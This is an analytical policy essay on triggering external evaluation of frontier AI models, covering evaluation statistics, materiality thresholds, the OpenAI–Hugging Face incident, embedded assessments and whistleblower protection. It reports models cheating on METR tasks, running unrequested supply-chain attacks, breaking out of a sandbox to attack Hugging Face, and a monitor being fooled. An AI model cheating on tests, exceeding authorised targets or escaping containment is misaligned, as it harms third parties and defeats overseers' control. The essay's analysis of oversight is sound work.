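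Real tests are often smaller than these. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave several models a suite of 95 cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. Even if all 95 tasks were expert-level, a score near 70% would have a standard error of almost 5 points, so the 2.8-point lead over Mythos Preview is very weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is more capable. The 19-point gain over GPT-5.4 is stronger evidence. But if only about a quarter of the tasks are expert-level, even that gain would not be statistically significant in an analysis that didn't account for the models taking the same tasks.

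GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all 10 attempts about 11% of the time, and its developer might then conclude that it couldn't carry out the attack.

### One model with three time horizons

METR measures how long a task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a human. Its 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, not the length of time the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

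METR (2026) calculated this horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways, because the model had cheated on some of the tasks.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

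The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. A result of 270 hours would be an enormous advance. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and also relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

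These results don't establish a substantial increase in risk, but a developer couldn't use them to rule one out. The cheating is itself a reason for outsiders to examine the model more closely, since a model that cheats on tests might also get around its instructions in real work.

METR concluded that an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was a "low-risk incremental improvement" with respect to two dangers, automated AI research and models copying themselves out of human control. The interval for the model's time horizon was wide, from 75 to 350 minutes, but METR also found no important changes in its architecture, training incentives or access to tools. Evaluators can therefore judge materiality with an imprecise score if they know what has changed and the danger is still distant.

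### A biology trial with 153 people

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested uplift more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks resembling steps in producing a virus, with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

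The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

The trial therefore neither shows nor rules out a substantial increase. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about a quarter of the time. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically to assess risk across the industry, then applying the results to comparable models. This makes sense because the studies are expensive, but a developer would still need a cheaper test to decide whether a new model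 was comparable.

### Simulated attacks on forbidden targets

The AI Security Institute also examined whether models attack targets outside their instructions. In a fully simulated environment, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Such attacks corrupt software that other people rely on. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers, were off during the test.

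Of these measurements, this is the best evidence of a substantial increase. The rate rose by 23 points and more than quadrupled, and the behaviour is clearly harmful. The percentages would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48, for example, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 0.6% of the time. But to complete an attack, a model has to be both willing and able. Sol may have tried as often as Astra and failed more, in which case Astra is more capable but no more inclined to exceed its instructions. The classifiers were also off, so the test measured risk before that safeguard. That suits a trigger for evaluation but is weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

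OpenAI's own test had the opposite result. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results could be correct, because models may respect a boundary in one setting and ignore it in another. But a developer whose trigger depended only on its own test would have concluded that this risk had fallen. The trigger should count an increase in risk on any credible test, even if another test shows a decrease.

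Evaluators can also miss rare behaviour by running a test too few times. In a separate incident on the live internet, UK AISI found that agents had gone beyond the limits of its tests in 10 of 122 runs. Only one of those 10 runs involved the model Sol, which was run 35 times in total. If Sol's true rate were 1 in 35, evaluators who ran the test ten times would miss the behaviour about 75% of the time.

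### Thresholds with numbers

A numerical threshold may still leave room for argument about what is substantial. Anthropic's research threshold, for example, can be met if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the new rate must be double both the rate the company would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.

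The threshold is clearly a doubling of the rate of progress, but Anthropic still has to choose a measure of progress, estimate what would otherwise have happened and decide how much of the difference came from AI. Detecting a doubling also takes time. With the ninefold and 81-fold yearly growth in the policy's example, effective scale would grow in three months by a factor of 1.7 at the normal rate or 3 at double the rate. If the measurement could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, roughly the precision of METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a result of 3 would be consistent with anything from 1.5 to 6, including normal progress. It would take about four months for growth at the doubled rate to exceed normal growth by more than this error. Anthropic can act sooner because the threshold also covers a doubling that it "expects", but it would then be relying on a forecast instead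 of a measurement.

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict buffers. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions.

Numerical thresholds work better when they measure something an outsider can observe. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, an early checkpoint for automated research was whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. If it couldn't, Anthropic ruled out the policy's two more dangerous levels of research ability. An outsider could have set such tasks and counted the successes. Reaching the checkpoint didn't mean a model was dangerous, so it was a suitable point for outsiders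 to start evaluating. The current policy acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

A threshold is less useful without a rule for unclear evidence. A trigger could require evaluation only if there is proof that risk has risen substantially, or require it unless the developer shows that risk has not. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took the second approach to the company's own safeguards. Anthropic had to make a strong case that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold. To do so, it had to identify the likely routes to harm, test for the necessary skills, try to draw out as much ability as a realistic attacker could, and forecast further improvement. If Anthropic couldn't make that case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

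The same standard suits external evaluation even better. A developer must rule out an increase in risk to avoid an outside evaluation, so it gains nothing from small or noisy tests and has a reason to test better. The standard also puts the burden of proof on the party with the model, the data and the staff.

GPT-5.6 shows how the choice of standard could matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company is "treating" all three models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but that none reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Less than two weeks earlier, METR had been unable to measure Sol's time horizon reliably. OpenAI may well have had good evidence of its own about self-improvement, but under a "cannot rule out" standard it would have to show that this evidence ruled out High capability.

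The standard needs to specify an ability, a margin and a level of confidence. For instance, an evaluation could be due unless the developer shows with 95% confidence that a model's score on a specified cyber benchmark has risen by less than 5 points. If the standard were read literally as requiring proof that a model is safe, every trivial update would be subject to outside evaluation, because a developer can never test every prompt, tool and attacker.

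With the 200-question benchmark, this would be demanding but possible. If two models got identical scores on separate samples of questions, the developer still couldn't exclude a rise of about 8 points (1.645 × 5), so the evaluation would go ahead. If the models instead answered the same questions and differed on 15% of them, the developer could exclude a rise of more than about 4.5 points and would avoid the evaluation. An observed gain of 1 point would raise that upper limit to about 5.5 points and trigger the evaluation.

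A harder problem is that tests that once ruled out danger stop doing so as models improve. Even METR's lowest estimate for Sol, 11.3 hours, is longer than the two-to-eight-hour tasks in Anthropic's old checkpoint. Anthropic also had trouble in February ruling out its earlier research threshold. Once a developer can't rule out a danger for any of its leading models, the standard requires evaluating all of them and no longer helps scarce evaluators choose which to evaluate first.

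## Who decides that the threshold has been crossed

The same test results can lead to different decisions depending on who applies the standard of proof. That may be the developer alone, the developer with a duty to report the decision to someone, an outside evaluator, or a regulator.

| Decider | What it knows | What it gains or loses by finding a change material | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Everything the company has recorded | Delay, expense and perhaps bad publicity | Same day |
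| Developer with a duty to notify | The same | The same, plus legal risk if it misleads the recipient | Same day, but the recipient may take months to react |
| Evaluator | What the developer lets it see | More work and influence, but perhaps a worse relationship with a company whose access it needs | Days or weeks, once it has access |
| Regulator | Published documents, reports and whatever it can compel | No lost sales, but criticism for slowing the industry | Days in an emergency, otherwise months |

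The developer knows the most about the model but also has the most to lose from a finding of materiality. Giving the decision to someone else improves the incentives, but whoever decides will usually know less.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get one. No law required a system card at the time, so OpenAI decided both what "frontier" meant and whether the model qualified.

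Whether the decision was reasonable depends on which model GPT-4.1 is compared with. In OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o, and it also beat the other OpenAI models listed. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3. Outsiders couldn't have made that comparison on the day GPT-4.1 was released, because o3 went on sale two days later. The comparison may still have been fair, since OpenAI presumably had o3's test results when it released GPT-4.1.

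OpenAI then published some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a new web page, and the matter ended there. Outsiders had already begun testing the model without being asked. Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford, told TechCrunch that after training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o did. A system card might have covered this kind of difference from a predecessor, although the difference doesn't make GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

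### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" rule

By the time of the next dispute, California's SB 53 had made companies' own safety frameworks binding. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework and therefore the law. The group said the High rating required safeguards against the model itself going rogue, for instance by sabotaging research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

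OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal use of a High model required these safeguards. The company said it had meant to require them only for a High model that could also work independently for long periods (long-range autonomy), and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

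OpenAI's reading makes technical sense, because a model that can't stay on task for long would struggle to sabotage anything. But the company announced this reading in the same document as the release, when the other reading would have put it in breach. It also applied different standards of proof to hacking and autonomy. It treated the model as High capability in hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but accepted a lack of evidence as sufficient for autonomy, even though it admitted that it had no robust test and relied on substitutes. If it had applied the "cannot rule out" standard to both, it would probably have needed the safeguards. It conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for that purpose.

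Two outside bodies had tested the model, but neither had any say in OpenAI's decision. The British institute took about ten hours to develop a way around the safeguard it was testing. The American centre, CAISI, saw the model still making new discoveries after tens of hours of analysis. That observation bears directly on the question OpenAI was deciding, though it doesn't prove long-range autonomy.

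The dispute has not been publicly resolved. Nolan reports that California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court seems to have ruled on the claim.

A similar argument followed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that an internal model involved in the attack appeared to meet the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Calvin said that at that level OpenAI must have certain safeguards before it continues development. He and Johnston had to infer the rating from news of the attack, but OpenAI had the test results and logs and could have rated the model much earlier.

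### When the developer has to notify someone

A duty to notify leaves the decision with the developer but gives others a chance to object. How useful it is depends on what the developer must disclose. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra did not state any tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of California's SB 53.

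OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It told Forlini that the newer document explains how its existing practices fit particular regulations. It did publish Preparedness Framework results for these models, including a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger most relevant to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. If so, readers of its system cards couldn't know, and a state official would have to ask the company.

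### Boeing's account of a design change

Aviation had a much stronger version of this arrangement when Boeing developed the 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

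The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, from September 2020, describes a 2013 Boeing meeting about how to present MCAS. According to the meeting notes, emphasising MCAS as a "new function" could lead to more certification work and pilot training, so staff proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

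In 2016 Boeing raised the most that MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents detailing this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements said they did not. Boeing asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials.

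An AI developer could do something similar by showing evaluators an early version of a model and then giving the final version better tools. But the comparison has limits. Boeing's engineers had designed the increase and could state it in degrees, whereas an AI developer may not know what further training has done. The FAA could also refuse certification, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. Few AI regulators have equivalent powers, and none could recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

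In December 2020, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. Manufacturers no longer have to judge whether such a system is significant enough to mention, a judgement Boeing got wrong. An AI law could likewise require developers to report a short list of changes, such as letting a model run code on the open internet, without first judging whether they are significant.

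### Letting the evaluator decide

An evaluator doesn't lose sales when it finds a change material, and it may gain work, so it could be biased towards testing too much. A fixed yearly allowance of evaluation days would reduce this bias, because an evaluator that spent 20 days on a trivial update would have 20 fewer for a dangerous one. A bias towards the developer is harder to remove, because a company may not invite back an evaluator it dislikes.

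The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, tried to address this in September 2026 with *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls for evaluators whose pay doesn't depend on their findings, whose funding would continue after an unflattering report, and who can speak directly to a company's board. Some signatories run organisations that would get the work, but these conditions would make them less dependent on the companies.

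Evaluators can work quickly once they are embedded in a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents in March 2026 and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access some of the infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An evaluator working under these limits could easily misjudge whether a change was material.

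In both cases the evaluators needed the company's agreement to begin. Of the timing options in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, only unannounced assessments are at the evaluator's discretion. The paper recommends that "material changes" prompt targeted investigations, but an evaluator has to know about a change before it can call it material. To address this, the paper proposes that developers give evaluators any information they request or tell them the specific reason for refusing. This would help, but evaluators can only request information they suspect exists.

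### What a regulator can find out

Unlike an evaluator, a regulator can demand answers, but they may be slow and incomplete. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, then sued on 16 November. The lawsuit came about four months after the attack, and OpenAI had released Astra in the meantime.

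The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with the state. The spokesperson also said the suit singled out OpenAI over something every major AI laboratory has faced.

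The two statutes on the complaint's first page concern unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither requires the state to show that OpenAI "substantially modified" a model or that a catastrophic risk "materially increased". A regulator that can use older, broader laws may prefer them to a new law with undefined terms. If so, courts will have fewer chances to define those terms.

Even the developer may know less than the table suggests. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. OpenAI had the logs, but apparently nobody had understood them in time, and a subpoena can't obtain an analysis that the company never made.

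Regulators also have their own interests. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all American venture capital, and according to the Los Angeles Times this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Half of the investment was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. A state that depends on such companies for tax revenue might hesitate to order a delay on weak evidence, although California did sue one of the two. Acting quickly also has risks, as when the US government suspended Anthropic's Fable without a systematic evaluation.

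### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators and regulators depend on employees who can tell them what has changed. Bonta's office publicly asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. According to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, a group of Republican attorneys general had demanded in August that OpenAI take no action against staff for protected whistleblowing.

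Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR had been his job, and he believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

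Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR.

OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, as well as a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described. It did not explain the further breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It agreed with the letter on preserving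 the ability to monitor models.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observed that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. That reflects OpenAI's reputation more than evidence about what happened. The public record is consistent with retaliation, with a real breach of confidentiality, or with some of each. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and an employee in regular contact with outsiders has more opportunities to do so. But colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what they are still allowed to say. The next employee who notices that a model has changed may decide not to mention it to an evaluator, even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

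The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions wouldn't prevent this. They call for candid one-to-one conversations with staff and protect evaluators from retaliation, but don't explicitly protect the staff. SB 53 has a similar gap. Its whistleblower protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, but not to an independent evaluator such as METR.

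### Presuming that a change is material

One remedy is to presume that certain changes are material unless the developer shows otherwise. These might include new tools, a new flagship model, or a model passing one of the company's own warning tests for the first time. GPT-4.1 would probably have qualified, and OpenAI could have tried to rebut the presumption by comparing the model with o3. Without a robust test for autonomy, OpenAI would have found it hard to rebut a presumption that GPT-5.3-Codex had that capability.

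The developer shouldn't judge its own rebuttal, or the presumption will change little. An evaluator could have five business days to object, after which the release could go ahead. This would delay some releases by a week, and evaluators would have to spend time reading rebuttals. The main objection is that the process could overwhelm evaluators, since companies change their models constantly. Limiting it to a short list of changes would prevent much of that, but the list would miss dangerous changes that nobody had thought to include.

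### Written reasons

Requiring a developer to write down why it did not seek external evaluation would take its staff perhaps a day, since they have already seen the test results. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows the benefit, because critics could challenge OpenAI's reasoning only after the company published it. Boeing's notes from 2013 also helped investigators, but only after passengers had died.

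Detailed reasons can become evidence in a lawsuit, so companies may have lawyers write vague ones. A standard form would make vagueness harder by having the developer enter the baseline, the old and new test scores, any added tools or removed safeguards, and whether anyone on its safety staff disagreed. The developer could send commercial secrets to a regulator and publish the rest.

### Spot checks

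Somebody then has to check whether a developer's reasons for not calling in outside evaluators are true. Suppose a developer makes 12 such decisions a year, and a regulator picks three at random for a full examination. Any one bad decision has a 25% chance of being picked. If each examination takes 20 business days, the three take 60, which is a lot for a field this small. The regulator could save time by first comparing the stated reasons with the company's internal records and testing the model only if they don't match.

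The penalty matters as much as the odds of selection. Suppose an evaluation would have delayed a release at a cost of $20 million. A 25% chance of California's maximum fine of $1 million comes to $250,000 on average, which won't deter anyone from skipping the evaluation. The fine would have to exceed $80 million. Alternatively, a developer that badly misjudged a change could lose the right to make these decisions for a year, and an evaluator would make them instead.

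The main objection to spot checks is that they come after release. They can improve later decisions and may lead a company to restrict a model it still controls, but they can't undo harm or retrieve open weights. They also miss any change the company never recorded as a decision.

### Protecting the people who know

Outsiders will usually learn of such changes only if an employee mentions them. Legislators could extend whistleblower protection to conversations with evaluators whom the company or a regulator has approved. The direct cost would be modest, mostly for investigating complaints. Companies would object that staff could reveal trade secrets or security details and then claim protection. This concern is serious for frontier models because a careless disclosure could help someone steal the weights. The law could limit the protection to information relevant to a model's risks and require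 approved evaluators to keep it confidential.

Legislators could also require a company that dismisses an evaluator's main contact to give the employee written reasons and send a copy to the regulator. In Korbak's case, this would have let an official compare both accounts without either side having to argue in public.

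## Materiality tests compared with fixed schedules and continuous evaluation

Written reasons, spot checks and whistleblower protection help outsiders check a developer's judgement that a change doesn't matter. A drafter could also rely less on that judgement by requiring an evaluation on fixed dates or at every major release, or by placing evaluators inside the company all year.

### Six ways to time an evaluation

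*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* compares four ways of timing an assessment and separately considers how long it should last. The table combines these options with evaluation at every major release. A materiality test is one kind of event-based trigger.

| Timing | What makes an evaluation due | Main benefit | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The developer and an evaluator agree on one | Easy to arrange, so good for trying out methods | Developers may agree more readily when they expect good results |
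| Every major release | A public launch | Outsiders can see when one is due | Misses models that only the company uses |
| Periodic | A date | Nobody has to judge the risk first | Changes between dates have to wait, and the developer can prepare |
| Event-based | A listed change, an incident or a material rise in risk | Sends evaluators where the risk has changed | Relies on the developer to notice and report the event |
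| Unannounced | The evaluator's choice | Shows how the company normally works | Disruptive and expensive |
| Continuous | Nothing, because the evaluators are already there | Leaves no gaps | Needs the most staff, who may grow too close to the company |

Event-based triggers make the best use of scarce evaluators, if they work. The paper's examples of events include major gains in capability, new tools, more inference compute and evidence that a safeguard has failed. But such events are hard to define precisely enough for a developer to know when it must notify the evaluators. Many are visible only inside the developer, so evaluators depend on accurate and prompt notice. Developers and evaluators may also disagree about whether an event justifies a review, or how broad the review should be. If the event is an incident, some of the harm may already have happened.

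A fixed schedule avoids these arguments. Illinois uses one for compliance, with annual audits, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an early example for risk. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, using the most capable internal models they had at the time, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of releases. The drawback is that changes aren't evaluated right away. If evaluations happen every six months, the average delay is three months for a change made at a random time. Halving the interval would halve that delay but double the work.

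Requiring evaluation of every major release is less simple than setting a fixed date, because somebody has to decide which releases are major. A developer could classify a release as not major, much as OpenAI claimed that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model.

Inspectors already make unannounced visits to food factories and nuclear sites. At an AI company they would need vetting, secure laptops and staff to answer questions at short notice, and the company might have to pause a training run. Unannounced visits are most useful for checking things that a company could tidy up in a week, such as its records of how it handled alerts.

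Continuous assessment has precedents in nuclear power, where at least two resident inspectors work at each American plant, and in banking, where federal examiners are permanently on site at institutions with assets above $500 billion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends this approach for frontier developers, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Periodic reviews with event-triggered follow-ups would serve in the meantime. On-site evaluators would still have to decide which changes to examine closely, but they could see the changes directly.

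Staffing is the obvious obstacle. METR has placed six people at Anthropic, about a fifth of METR's workforce if it still employs roughly 30, so covering five developers this way would take its entire staff. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may also become less critical of them, though colleagues who work elsewhere could review their findings.

### The first two embedded assessments

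The evidence for embedded assessment so far comes mainly from METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 and the investigation at OpenAI that summer, both short engagements. At Anthropic, METR's one evaluator tested only part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The monitoring missed some of the agents' activity, and METR found ways to fool it. At least one flaw would have been very hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which supports the case for working on site. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. METR's public account doesn't mention testing whether alerts reached the right people in time, and METR and Anthropic made only tentative plans for a follow-up.

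The assessment at OpenAI in July and August followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit carried it out. They had planned two days on site but spent six, after OpenAI agreed to two more visits. They had to make sense of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the AI agents that helped them used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. An estimated 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

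The investigators concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test they were taking would be scored. This finding is useful because it suggests how training may have contributed to the attack. But OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms.

The two engagements show that a few people with good access can find important problems quickly, and that two days would have been too short at OpenAI. Because both engagements were ad hoc, they don't show how well a materiality test or a schedule works.

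### What a release-based trigger misses

The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal. OpenAI was still testing their hacking abilities in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, so an evaluation tied to public release would not yet have been due.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument about the usual practice of testing a model's final version shortly before launch. Such testing couldn't have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, had a stake in this argument because it wanted embedded work and soon obtained some at OpenAI, but the order of events alone proves its point.

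Testing only the final version can also miss behaviour that was visible earlier. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. If further training taught a model to stop mentioning evaluation, evaluators who saw only the final version might wrongly conclude that the model behaved the same whether or not it was being tested.

Extending the trigger to models that a company uses internally would not have been enough to prevent the attack. The weaknesses were partly in the sandbox and in OpenAI's monitoring, since OpenAI did not apply its usual checks on models' reasoning to these tests. Comparing the new model's benchmark scores with an old model's would not have revealed either weakness. The trigger has to cover a developer's testing environment as well as its models.

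### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators with ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-like access too. By the end of November, Anthropic had come closer than OpenAI to keeping its promise.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's team has office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of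 Anthropic's systems and the company's own.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture looks less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

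OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the programme's terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against their developer. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

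Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests of whether models deceive, manipulate or cheat. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's, that OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, and that OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about internal-only models, the kind that attacked Hugging Face, but its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

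NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is glad the pilot exists but thinks it clearly falls short of the pledge. His view seems right, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027.

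These assessments depend on a period of time, or in METR's case on which training run is the largest. None began because somebody found that risk had materially risen. They also require the companies' continued consent, since all the access is voluntary.

### When an evaluation is worth its cost

A drafter who keeps a materiality test has to decide how likely a material increase in risk must be before an evaluation is due, and a simple calculation helps. Let *p* be the chance that a model's risk has materially increased, *L* the expected loss if the increase goes unnoticed, *r* the share of that loss that an evaluation would avert, and *C* the evaluation's cost.

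Without an evaluation, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, it is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, plus the cost *C*. The evaluation is therefore worth doing when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

Suppose an evaluation costs $1 million and would avert half of a $100 million loss. For the evaluation to be worth its cost, *p* needs to exceed only 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 2%. These values are invented, but $1 million is a believable cost, given what the investigators at OpenAI spent on computing alone.

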